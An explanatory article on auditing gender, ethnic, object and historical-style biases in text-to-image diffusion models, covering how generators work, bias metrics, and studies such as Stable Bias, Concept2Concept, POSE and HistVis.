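# Auditing bias in image-generating models through their learned associations

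## How image generators work and what counts as bias

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a machine-learning system that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, Black Forest Labs' FLUX and OpenAI's DALL-E. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. During training, the models acquire learned associations, which are tendencies for one concept, such as a job or a century, to evoke another, such as a gender or a style of picture. For example, the prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, age or skin colour, or the room, so learned associations supply much of this detail in the picture.

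Many of these associations are harmless, and a generator could not draw anything without them. Others repeat social and historical stereotypes. Bias here means a systematic skew in who appears or how they appear, which an auditor judges against a stated reference such as equal shares or labour statistics. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats bias as a measurement and fairness as a norm. An auditor can count 90 men among 100 generated doctors, but needs a further argument to establish what the number should be.

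### From prompt to picture

The generators in most published audits are diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from a random start in many small steps. The network learns to do this from damaged pictures. In training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε, and the network has to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a process that amounts to this mixture at step t:

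x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the last mixture is almost pure noise. Training lowers the squared error of the prediction. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 instead use a straight line between image and noise, x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, and learn the direction of travel along it. The change matters little for an audit, since Smith and colleagues find that bias can enter both designs at the same points.

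Suppose a user types "a photo of a doctor". A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are vectors that represent its words or the whole sentence. Many generators use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Some use a language model such as T5, either alone or alongside CLIP. The encoder is often frozen while the image network trains, so it keeps the associations it had already learned. If the embedding of "doctor" is closer to those of male terms than to those of female terms, there is a skew before the model generates any image.

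The image begins as a grid of random numbers. One number, the seed, determines that grid, so two prompts with the same seed start from identical noise, a property auditors routinely use. The grid is smaller than the final picture because Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the denoising from pixel space into a compressed "latent" space. A separate network, the autoencoder, learns to shrink images and restore them, and the diffusion model works only on the shrunken version. With eightfold compression on each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

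Then the denoising network runs, commonly between 20 and 50 times. In many models each step involves two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = v(empty) + λ · [v(prompt) − v(empty)]

The guidance scale λ multiplies everything the prompt contributes to the step, including any gender association of the word "doctor".

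An image's layout is mostly settled in the early steps. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated a man and a woman in the same job from the same seed and decoded the unfinished images at intermediate steps. The difference in layout between the two reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10 to 20% of the steps. Later steps mostly add detail. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the latent grid into pixels. Based on how compression works, Smith and colleagues suspect a loss here too, because compression that suits the dominant features of the training data may discard finer ones, such as particular skin tones or cultural artefacts.

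Where exactly the words meet the picture depends on the denoising network. Earlier diffusion models use a U-Net, which narrows its representation of the image to a bottleneck in the middle and then widens it again. (The activations at the bottleneck, meaning the numbers that the network computes there, go by the name h-space, and directions in that space often match visible attributes.) Words enter a U-Net through cross-attention:

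Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each region of the image produces a query, which is a row of Q. Each word of the prompt produces a key and a value, which are rows of K and V. The number of entries in each query and key vector is d. The softmax turns the matches between a query and the keys into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the sum of the values, weighted accordingly. For a region that is turning into a white coat, the word "doctor" may thus get a large weight. Self-attention applies the same operation between image regions, so that one part of the picture can depend on another. In this design, the image draws on the text embeddings without changing them.

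Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) introduced a multimodal version for Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. This transformer splits the latent image into small patches and puts them in a single sequence with the words of the prompt. Text and image have separate weights but share the attention operation, so information flows in both directions and the representation of the word "doctor" can change as the image is generated. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAIRFLOW* that auditors cannot directly reuse methods that depend on a U-Net's bottleneck or its separate cross-attention maps, because the multimodal transformer has neither.

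### What the prompt leaves open

A sentence can omit details that a photograph has to show. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits most of the visual information in a scene. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a cutting instrument without naming it. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" leaves open what counts as breakfast or a pet, which varies between societies, and "a man counting money in a car" doesn't specify the kind of banknotes or which side the steering wheel is on. A writer can mention "a boss addressing workers" in English without specifying anyone's gender, but a realistic picture of the boss's face will usually suggest one.

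A model fills in the details a prompt leaves out according to what it learned in training. Diffusion training fits the network to a set of images and captions, and the pictures it generates then follow the distribution of that data. If most of the doctors in the data are men, most random seeds will produce a male doctor. The seed determines which doctor appears in a given picture, while the learned associations determine how often each kind of doctor appears across many seeds. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, observe that the process that gives "a photo of flowers" its colour also produces men for professional roles and repeatedly produces Donald Trump for "USA President".

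One picture of a male doctor is not evidence of bias, because the generator had to show some particular doctor. A series of pictures can be evidence, but that depends on what a generator should do when a prompt leaves details open. Hutchinson and colleagues describe two policies. Under "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the picture should be as vague as the text, for example by showing a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer. Under "ambiguity in, diversity out", the system should return a set of images that covers the range of readings. They expect the diversity policy to be easier to apply, since much linguistic ambiguity has no visual equivalent, though it raises the question of which possibilities belong in the set. An auditor who counts men and women across a hundred images has in effect adopted the diversity policy.

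### Kinds of bias

Researchers have measured skew in who appears more than any other kind of bias. The auditor uses a prompt that doesn't specify identity, then compares the shares of genders, age groups or skin tones in the output with a reference. A separate comparison is with the training data, and if the output is more skewed than that data, the difference is called amplification. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which about 10% of the people generated for "engineer" were women, although women made up 25% of the training examples.

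Counting stops working once the user asks for "a woman working as a firefighter" and gets one. What may remain is depiction bias, a difference in how people appear when the prompt already fixes who they are. Chakraborty and colleagues define it through pairs of images that share an occupation and a seed and differ only in the word "man" or "woman". Let φ(x) list visual facts about image x that the request does not determine, such as pose, gaze, held objects and clothing. The depiction bias for an occupation is then the average over seeds of

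φ(image of the woman) − φ(image of the man)

Hair length and beards do not count as bias, because the user asked for a gender and these are ways of showing it. The researchers also measure the same difference for prompts with no occupation, and subtract this baseline to separate how a model draws women in general from what a particular job adds.

They applied this to 20 occupations and four generators, and found differences that counting men and women would not have revealed. In all four generators, women were less often at work and more often idle or posing for the camera. One model, PixArt-Σ, drew the man doing the job in 18 of the 20 occupations. This gap in activity appeared only when the prompt included a job. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, and this age gap appeared in plain portraits too.

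Objects and settings also carry stereotypes. In the same experiments, images of men included the tools of their trade, as well as watches and glasses that the prompt did not call for, and a male hairdresser appeared in a barbershop. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people in the Global South looked for failures of image generators, collected cases from India. The prompt "A religious Indian" produced only Hindu imagery. A participant from Karnataka, in southern India, found that "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies, and others reported pictures of children at work when the prompt gave no reason for it. Such reports show that these pictures occur and identify categories that a researcher elsewhere might never have thought to test, but they do not measure how often the pictures occur.

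A model misrepresents the past when a prompt sets a scene in an earlier period and the model fills it with people, objects or a picture style that do not fit that period. The standard for judging these images is the historical record, in which groups may appear in very unequal shares. Google paused the generation of people in its Gemini system after a public backlash over images that Chen and colleagues describe as historically inaccurate and biased.

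All four kinds matter mainly because of representational harm, which comes from unfair depictions of a group and the stereotypes they help to form. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how users experience Stable Diffusion's pictures, contrasts it with allocational harm, which denies people an opportunity or a resource, such as a loan. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups among the forms of representational harm. A system erases a group when it fails to recognise people or attributes that belong to that group.

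A skew in the output may cause harm, but it is not itself a harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), which is about language systems, treats the harm as the effect in the world and the system's behaviour as its cause. If that carries over to pictures, an audit measures the behaviour, and showing harm requires evidence about viewers. Smith and colleagues cite such evidence from user studies, in which skewed images changed what people believed about the make-up of real groups.

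### Putting a number on a skew

For skew in who appears, a common score is the fairness discrepancy, which Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, proposed before text-to-image diffusion models existed. It is the Euclidean distance between the shares of groups in the output, p, and the shares in a reference distribution, r:

FD = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² )

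Suppose a generator returns 90% men and 10% women for "a photo of a doctor", and the reference is equal shares. Each share is off by 0.4, so the discrepancy is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = √0.32, or about 0.57. A perfect match gives 0. Shi and colleagues measured a similar discrepancy, 0.564, for gender in Stable Diffusion, averaged over four occupations.

The score measures the size of an imbalance but not its direction, so 90% women would also give 0.57. Its maximum depends on the number of groups. With equal shares as the reference and every image in a single group, the score is 0.71 for two groups, 0.82 for three and 0.87 for four. The same Stable Diffusion model scored 0.558 for race in four categories, nearly the same as for gender, but that is 64% of the possible maximum, compared with 80% for gender. The score also depends on the chosen reference. Measured against a workforce of 60% men, the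 output with 90% men would score 0.42.

A person or a program also has to label the pictures. Choi and colleagues assume a highly accurate classifier. If the classifier mislabels one picture in ten of each gender, a true split of 90 to 10 is measured as 82 to 18, and the discrepancy falls from 0.57 to 0.45 although the generator has not changed. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) presents a statistical model that accounts for such errors.

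### Reading an association and testing it

An output audit uses only prompts and the images they produce. Anyone who can use a generator can run this kind of audit, and it is usually the only option for outsiders studying closed commercial systems. An internal audit reads or changes what happens inside the model, so it requires access to the model's weights and activations. Four tools are common in internal audits.

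A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's activations. Zaleska and colleagues generated images from open prompts such as "a photo of a person", labeled them with a separate classifier, and then trained probes to predict those labels from the activations at each layer and step. High accuracy means the activations at that layer and step contain the attribute in an easily readable form.

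A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. These features are easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, Shi and colleagues found separate features for short hair and for a moustache that both contributed to the gender of a generated face.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see which part of the model changes the result. Chen and colleagues used the same seed to run two prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race, then replaced one layer's output in the first run with that layer's output from the second. The closer the patched picture came to the second, the more that layer mattered for the attribute.

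Steering adds a vector to the activations during generation to shift an attribute in one direction. The vector can come from a probe, whose weights give the direction that separates, say, men from women. A multiplier sets the strength of the shift.

Probes and sparse autoencoders, used by themselves, let an auditor examine a model's activations without changing them. Attention maps, which show which image regions draw on which words, are also purely observational. A probe can detect gender information in activations even if later layers never use it. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes attention as an attribution signal rather than a full account of the mechanism, and warns that users may take its visualisations as proof of cause. To show that an association inside the model produces the skew in the pictures, an auditor has to change the association and see whether the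 pictures change.

A feature's activity can be a poor guide to how much it influences the result. Shi and colleagues worked with P2, a diffusion model that generates faces without a prompt and had a fairness discrepancy of 0.226 for gender. Altering the most active sparse features raised the discrepancy to 0.303, while altering the features that most strongly influenced a gender classifier's output lowered it to 0.002.

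An intervention that works is stronger evidence. Zaleska and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion along directions from their probes and reduced its gender discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.087, so those directions can control gender. But a large enough push might change the picture through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Output audits can also establish causes. In Chakraborty and colleagues' same-seed pairs, only the gender word differs, so it must be what makes the woman look up from her work. An auditor cannot determine from the pictures alone which layer, feature or word vector carried the effect.

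## Measuring associations in the generated images

An output audit estimates a learned association by labelling and counting what appears in many images generated from the same prompt. Early audits mostly labelled the apparent gender or ethnicity of the people in the images. Later ones also label objects, colours, poses and gazes, and some do not use a list of attributes chosen in advance.

### From examples to counts

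In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) found that a broad range of ordinary prompts mentioning a trait, an occupation or an object produced stereotypes, whether or not the prompt mentioned anyone's identity. They also found that some prompts for basic traits or social roles produced images that presented whiteness as an ideal. The stereotypes persisted when users explicitly asked for the opposite, and despite the safeguards companies had added. In *Demographic Stereotypes*, a policy brief on the same work, Ladhak, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn that users often don't know how much stereotyped material the training images contain. These examples establish that stereotypes occur, but how common they are remains uncertain because a different choice of prompts could give a different impression.

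In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) took 146 occupations from US labour statistics and generated portraits of each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. They used a captioning program to describe every portrait and counted how often the captions mentioned a man or a woman. Of the captions that mentioned either, the share mentioning a woman was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. In the labour statistics, women's share of the same occupations averages 47%.

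This count depends on a program that labels people as women based on how they look. Luccioni and colleagues object to such labels because a fictional person has no actual gender or ethnicity, so they developed a second method that compares images without labeling the people in them. They generated 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts, which combined four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person") with 17 options for ethnicity. A vision model turned each portrait into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 groups of similar-looking portraits. The researchers then matched every occupational portrait to one of these groups.

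Each group is characterized by the prompts that produced its members. The largest group's members came mostly from prompts for white people who were men or of unspecified gender, and 40% of all the occupational portraits fell into it. To compare the groups with the workforce, the researchers sorted the occupations into five bands by the share of workers who are women. In the band that averages 68% women, 54% of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 portraits fell into groups associated with the word "woman", but only 22% of the DALL-E 2 portraits did. In the band with the most Black workers, where they make up 22% of the workforce, 4.5% of the DALL-E 2 portraits fell into groups associated with "Black".

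These percentages are approximate because the groups are mixed. Some groups associated with "woman" also contain many portraits from prompts for non-binary people. The method is better suited to comparing generators, since any error in the groups affects all of them. It gives a consistent ranking, in which DALL-E 2 under-represents women and Black people the most.

### Larger counts

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, extended the counting beyond jobs. Their 3,217 prompts covered everyday activities, places, objects and occupations, and five open generators from the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 families made 200 images for each. A detector located the people in every image. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, then judged each person's apparent gender from a cropped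 picture, so that the background had less influence on the answer. It was right on 228 of 229 test photographs that people had labelled. The researchers discarded images without a recognisable person and images that showed both men and women, which left about 2.3 million of the original 3.2 million. For each prompt they calculated

female ratio = images of women / (images of women + images of men)

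The averages for groups of similar prompts follow traditional gender roles closely:

| Kind of prompt | High female ratio | Low female ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | baby care 88%, crafts 85% | football 2%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | schools 68%, childcare 60% | car-related places 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
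| Occupations | nursing 96%, care work 86% | construction 1%, woodworking 1% |

Prompts about places mostly produced images of men, and few kinds of place had a female majority. Men seem to be the default unless something in the prompt is stereotypically feminine. Prompts about money, such as worrying about it, had a female ratio of 24%.

For 365 of the occupations, the images can be compared with labour statistics. Among occupations where most US workers are men, the images showed an even higher share of men in 79 to 88%, depending on the generator. Among those where most workers are women, the images showed an even higher share of women in only 41 to 63%. Girrbach and colleagues call this amplification, but they compare the images with the workforce rather than the training data. A generator's images could be more skewed than the workforce simply because it reproduces training images that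 already are.

The five generators largely matched in which prompts produced women and which produced men. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one model, although all five come from two related families.

Whether newer generators are less biased is harder to establish. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024, but they measured something much broader than social bias. They prompted each model for 100 objects, with three images per object, and compared the objects in the prompt with those in a caption of the image. If X is the set of objects in the prompt and Y the set in the caption, their hallucination score for the image is

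1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

If a prompt for an apple produces an image of an apple on a tree, the image scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, because one of its two objects was not requested. The tree is a harmless learned association. Two further scores measured how unevenly the unrequested objects were distributed and how often a classifier failed to recognise the requested object. General-purpose models improved over the period, while models that hobbyists had tuned for art or anime got worse, often because they drew the same character or style regardless of the prompt. A model that improved on all three scores could still draw only men when prompted for a doctor.

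### Looking for concepts nobody listed

An auditor who counts men and women will not notice a skew in anything else. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, introduced a method called Concept2Concept that starts from whatever the images contain. The auditor writes N prompts, or draws them from a dataset of real prompts, and generates K images from each. An object detector with an open vocabulary, meaning one that has no fixed list of labels, then names the things it finds and marks where they are. These names are the concepts. How often a concept c appears, and how often it appears together with another concept c′, are simple shares:

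P(c) = images with c / (N × K)

P(c, c′) = images with both c and c′ / (N × K)

Two common concepts will often share an image by chance, so the method can also compare each pair with expectation. One of the measures it borrows for this is lift, which divides the observed share by the share that would result if the concepts were unrelated:

lift = P(c, c′) / (P(c) × P(c′))

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 images contain a woman and 100 contain glasses. If the two were unrelated, about 40 images would contain both. If 80 do, the lift is 2, meaning they appear together twice as often as expected. The same kind of comparison can identify an object that is out of place in a scene, such as an anachronism in a historical one.

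Another measure, the coefficient of variation, shows whether a concept depends on the wording of the prompt. It is the standard deviation of the concept's share across prompts, divided by its average share. A concept that appears in half the images under every prompt has a coefficient of 0. One that appears in 90% of the images under one prompt and 10% under another has the same average, but its coefficient is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so something in the first prompt triggers it.

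In a small demonstration, Abdel Magid and colleagues used a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL to generate images of young, middle-aged and old people jogging, sprinting or running. About 60% of the images for "jogging" contained the concept "woman", while about 80% of those for "running" contained "man". Few auditors would have thought to compare these two words, because they mean nearly the same thing.

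Abdel Magid and colleagues also used the method to quantify a complaint from an earlier interview study, in which focus groups said that image generators reduce disabled people to a few stock figures. They generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and nearly all the images for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. The prompt for cerebral palsy mostly produced young boys, and the one for chronic illness often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. People with a limb difference usually wore shorts, which displayed the limb. The concept "stick" repeatedly appeared with "shorts", and in the marked regions the researchers found branch-like objects that may have been attempts at crutches.

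Another case study examined a collection of synthetic images generated from the class names of ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers. The concept "dreadlocks" appeared with "beanie", "mask" and "ski". The images for "ski" and "ski mask" showed people with particular skin tones and hairstyles, but no skiing. The prompt "redbone", the name of a breed of hound, also produced images of people, and "turnstile" produced images of the band Turnstile. In Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of prompts and the images that users preferred, the method uncovered sexual abuse material that the dataset's keyword filter had missed, and the creators took the dataset offline.

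Abdel Magid and colleagues tried to reproduce older counts, with mixed results. With the *Stable Bias* prompts, they found women in 28% of the images, close to the original 31% for Stable Diffusion 2. With the job prompts from an earlier audit by Vice's group, they found 20%, compared with the original 32%. They think this is probably because many of these images contained no detectable person. The measured percentage of women therefore depends partly on which images are counted.

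The method also depends on the detector, because a concept the detector cannot name will not appear in the results. When the researchers ran five detectors on the images of runners and joggers, the detectors returned noticeably different concepts. None of the five is suited to finding an artistic style, which is a property of the whole picture.

### Cars for women, laptops for men

A demographic word can also change a picture that contains no people. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Cars Have Stereotypes* with prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". They paired each of eight everyday objects with nine groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity, and added a prompt for each object that mentioned no group. Five generators, including GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro, each made 20 images per prompt, or 8,000 in all.

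As in Concept2Concept, the researchers did not choose all the features themselves. They gave a vision-language model a sample of images of each object, without saying which group the images were for, and it proposed four attributes that varied among them, such as body type and wheel design for cars. The researchers added four attributes that apply to every object, such as colour. The same model then assigned values to all the images, and a human check confirmed 92% of the 1,040 assignments it covered.

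To compare two groups, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions that is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the groups have no value in common. If all the cars for men are black, and half of those for women are black and half pink, the divergence for colour is about 0.31. For the body type of cars, the divergence between men and women averaged 1.0. The cars for men were mostly sedans, while those for women were compact cars and hatchbacks. In two generators, "cup for women" produced menstrual cups.

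Many outputs were also uniform. Measuring eight attributes for each of the 400 combinations of generator, object and prompt gives 3,200 distributions. In 852 of these (26.6%), all 20 images had the same value. For example, every laptop FLUX generated for women was rose gold. Some of this uniformity probably doesn't reflect bias, since one of the attributes is whether the background contains text.

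Averaged over all attributes, objects and generators, images from prompts without a demographic word differed least from those for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234), and most from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). Choi and colleagues conclude that the default object is implicitly designed for the groups whose images it most resembles. Another possibility is that the phrase "for middle-aged people" has few visual associations and so barely changes the picture, and the score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

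It is also unclear how different the cars should be. The researchers acknowledge that real buyers may have different tastes, and they had no data on preferences to use as a reference. Uniformity is easier to criticise, because any plausible group of women would want laptops in more than one colour.

In a test of three generators, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the gap between groups by 31% on average. However, the images within each group became more alike in GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, because these generators defaulted to a new standard design. Only FLUX.2 Pro both reduced the gap and produced more varied images. An audit that measured only the gap between groups would have rated all three as improved.

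### How the same job looks on a man and a woman

When the prompt fixes who appears, an audit can measure only depiction bias. Chakraborty and colleagues built their audit, POSE, for this case. They used the prompt "A realistic photograph of a man working as" followed by an occupation, then replaced "man" with "woman" and kept the same seed. They made 50 such pairs for each of 20 occupations, which ranged from electricians (2.9% women in the US workforce) to hairdressers (92.1%). They tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ.

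Earlier audits of depiction chose which features to measure in advance, such as smiles or clothing, whereas POSE draws its features from the images. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, described every image under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, attire, grooming and objects. It had to call the subject only "the person" and never infer gender, age or qualities such as competence. Without this rule, Gemini might have described the same expression as friendly on a woman and confident on a man, and the audit would have measured Gemini's own stereotypes.

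A program then grouped similar phrases into a vocabulary of between 533 and 599 concepts per generator, such as "holding a tool". The researchers fixed this vocabulary before comparing men with women. Some of the hundreds of concepts will differ between the two groups by chance, and an auditor who chose the vocabulary after seeing the gaps could favor those concepts. Finally, Gemini marked whether each concept was present in each image, because a free description can leave out something plainly visible.

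To isolate what the job adds, the researchers subtracted the gap in plain portraits, which they generated from "A realistic photograph of a man" and "a woman". The result is a difference-in-differences:

role-specific gap = (woman − man, with the job) − (woman − man, without a job)

Each term is the share of images in which the concept appears. With invented numbers for engineers, the calculation looks like this:

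| Concept | Woman − man, as engineers | Woman − man, no job | Role-specific gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing a task | 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 | 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Smiling | 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 | 0.60 − 0.35 = +0.25 | +0.05 |

The gaps in working and smiling are equally large among the engineers. Almost all of the gap in working comes from the job, but most of the gap in smiling would exist without it.

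In the real data, plain portraits did not show the gap between men working and women posing, or a gap in head position. The missing activity gap is partly expected, because hardly anyone in a plain portrait is performing a task. Head position is better evidence that the job matters, because people in portraits can also look up or down. Bare shoulders, in contrast, were far more common on women in plain portraits, and the difference disappeared when people wore work clothes.

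The gaps in pose, activity and objects tended to be larger in occupations with few women, and the correlation was statistically significant in three of the four generators. Women looked younger than men in almost every combination of job and generator. The age gap averaged 1.8 years in the generator where it was smallest and 9.1 years in PixArt-Σ, where it reached 23.7 years for janitors. In the other three generators, the age gap grew with the job's pay, so the women shown as lawyers, doctors and executives were among the most youthful.

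These gaps ran in the same direction in all four generators, but their ranking by occupation differed. The rank correlations between generators were only 0.04 to 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Girrbach and colleagues had found strong agreement on who appears, though they compared more closely related models and used a much wider range of prompts. Still, an auditor cannot assume that the occupations with the worst depiction bias in one generator will also be the worst in another.

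The size of the gaps is less certain than their direction. When a second vision-language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same questions about 800 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, every key gap had the same direction, but the gap in performing a task was 19 percentage points instead of 6. The researchers used no human annotators and tested only one English sentence, using the words "man" and "woman", so the results may not extend to other wordings or to non-binary people.

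### Testing when the difference arises

The early split in layout that Chakraborty and colleagues saw in the unfinished images was 80% complete after about 11 or 12% of the steps in three generators, but only after about 25% in PixArt-Σ. This timing is only an observation, so the researchers had to change the early steps to test whether they fix the layout.

In one experiment, the prompt for one gender guided the early steps of image generation, and the prompt for the other gender guided the rest. The final images kept 57 to 81% of the first gender's layout, and often the first gender too. The second gender appeared in 71% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, 81% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 50% from FLUX.1, and all images from PixArt-Σ, where gender takes shape later.

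The main test averages the two genders. At each step i, the sampler follows

½ · [v(man) + v(woman)] while i ≤ K

v(requested gender) once i > K

where v is the guided prediction for each prompt. With the same seed, a request for a man and a request for a woman now go through exactly the same first K steps and separate only afterwards. If the layout were still open at step K, the later steps could again put the man at the machine and the woman in front of the camera. If the early steps have settled it, the two final images should share a layout.

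The researchers measured the result with a signed score that combines pose, gaze, activity, framing and objects. A positive score means that the woman's image resembles the generator's depictions of women in other occupations more than the man's image does. The researchers also added up the absolute values of the role-specific gaps.

| Generator | Steps averaged | Signed gap, before → after | Role-specific gap left | Images with requested gender |
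|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 20 of 50 | 0.42 → 0.03 | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 10 of 28 | 0.61 → 0.02 | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 6 of 28 | 0.56 → 0.12 | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 8 of 20 | 0.83 → 0.14 | 40% | 100% |

Most of the signed gap disappeared, so the early steps control the layout. The role-specific gaps fell less, but part of the remainder is noise, because a sum of absolute values stays above zero even when men and women differ only by chance. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the remaining role-specific gaps were no larger than chance would produce.

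The averaged steps make up 21 to 40% of the process, so this comparison alone cannot confirm that the first 10 to 20% are decisive. Averaging fewer steps comes closer to confirming it. In FLUX.1, averaging only the first 4 of 28 steps reduced the signed gap from 0.51 to 0.14. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, averaging the first four steps removed only about half of the gap, and removing the rest took eight.

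The comparison with Fair Diffusion, an earlier method that strengthens or weakens chosen concepts during generation, shows why the audit needs both measures. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion reduced the signed gap to 0.02 but raised the sum of the role-specific gaps to 129% of its original size. It had reversed some of the roles; in one pair of janitors, for example, the woman mopped while the man stood by. The generator looked fair on average because gaps in opposite directions cancel in a signed score.

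Averaging the early steps leaves much of the bias in place. The gap in expression, clothing and jewellery, which was about twice as large as the gap in layout, fell by only 13 to 28%, and the age gap by 29 to 40%. These details form in the later steps, after the averaging has stopped. Jewellery on women even became slightly more common. The gap in activity closed because more women and fewer men were shown working than before. The apparent skin tone also changed in about half of the pairs. Because the method needs a requested gender, it doesn't affect which gender appears when the prompt doesn't specify one.

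### Where the association sits

The timing experiments go beyond an output audit because they involve reading and changing the predictions inside the sampler. They show that the difference between two images arises early in sampling, but not which part of the model it comes from. Every denoising step uses both the text embeddings and the network's learned weights, and either could encode the association between women and posing.

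Audits that use only finished pictures reveal even less about the source of a bias. Luccioni and colleagues note that image generators consist of many modules and that it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a bias. If 90 of 100 images of doctors show men, the cause could be the text encoder's embedding of "doctor" or the denoising network's response to that embedding. In a commercial system, software may also have added words to the prompt, a possibility that Luccioni and colleagues could not rule out for DALL-E 2. The pictures could be identical in all of these cases, so an auditor needs access to the model's internals to tell them apart. BiasMap, for example, looks for demographic associations in the model's cross-attention maps.

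## How generators depict the past

Adding "in the 18th century" to a prompt can change the medium of the picture, the objects in it and the people it shows. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) introduces HistVis, a benchmark that measures these three associations separately. Its prompts have the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]" and combine 100 activities common to many periods, such as cooking, praying or listening to music, with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and five decades from the 1910s to the 1990s. Three open generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, each made ten images per prompt, 30,000 in all. The activities are the same in every period, so a consistent difference between the images for two periods must come from the words that name the periods.

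### Engravings, paintings and black-and-white photographs

None of the prompts mentions a picture style. To find out which style each generator supplies, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained a classifier on pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection. It distinguishes drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, and it labelled about 90% of a held-out set correctly. Photographs with almost no colour form a sixth class, monochrome. The score for model m and period t is the share of the most common style s:

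VSD(m, t) = max over s of P_m(s | t)

If 930 of a model's 1,000 images for a period look like engravings, its visual style dominance (VSD) is 0.93. The results for six of the ten periods were:

| Period | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL | SDXL, photorealism requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting 0.88 | painting 0.86 | engraving 0.93 | engraving 0.83 |
| 19th century | painting 0.58 | painting 0.64 | engraving 0.61 | engraving 0.51 |
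| 1910s | monochrome 0.75 | monochrome 0.82 | monochrome 0.73 | painting 0.78 |
| 1950s | monochrome 0.50 | monochrome 0.54 | monochrome 0.66 | illustration 0.82 |
| 1990s | photograph 0.95 | photograph 0.96 | illustration 0.50 | illustration 0.56 |
| 21st century | photograph 0.84 | photograph 0.94 | illustration 0.83 | illustration 0.90 |

A high score alone is not evidence of bias, since few people would object to a model depicting the 21st century in photographs. The dominant style changes with the period, which is evidence that models associate particular styles with particular periods. SDXL, however, produces illustrations even for the present, so its illustrations of the 1990s probably have little to do with that decade.

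For the last column, the researchers asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and used a negative prompt to steer the sampler away from black and white. Most images of the 17th century still looked like engravings. Monochrome became less common in images of the 1910s and 1950s, but it was replaced by paintings and illustrations, not colour photographs. The classifier may have mislabelled some of these images, because the researchers measured its accuracy on WikiArt pictures, not generated ones.

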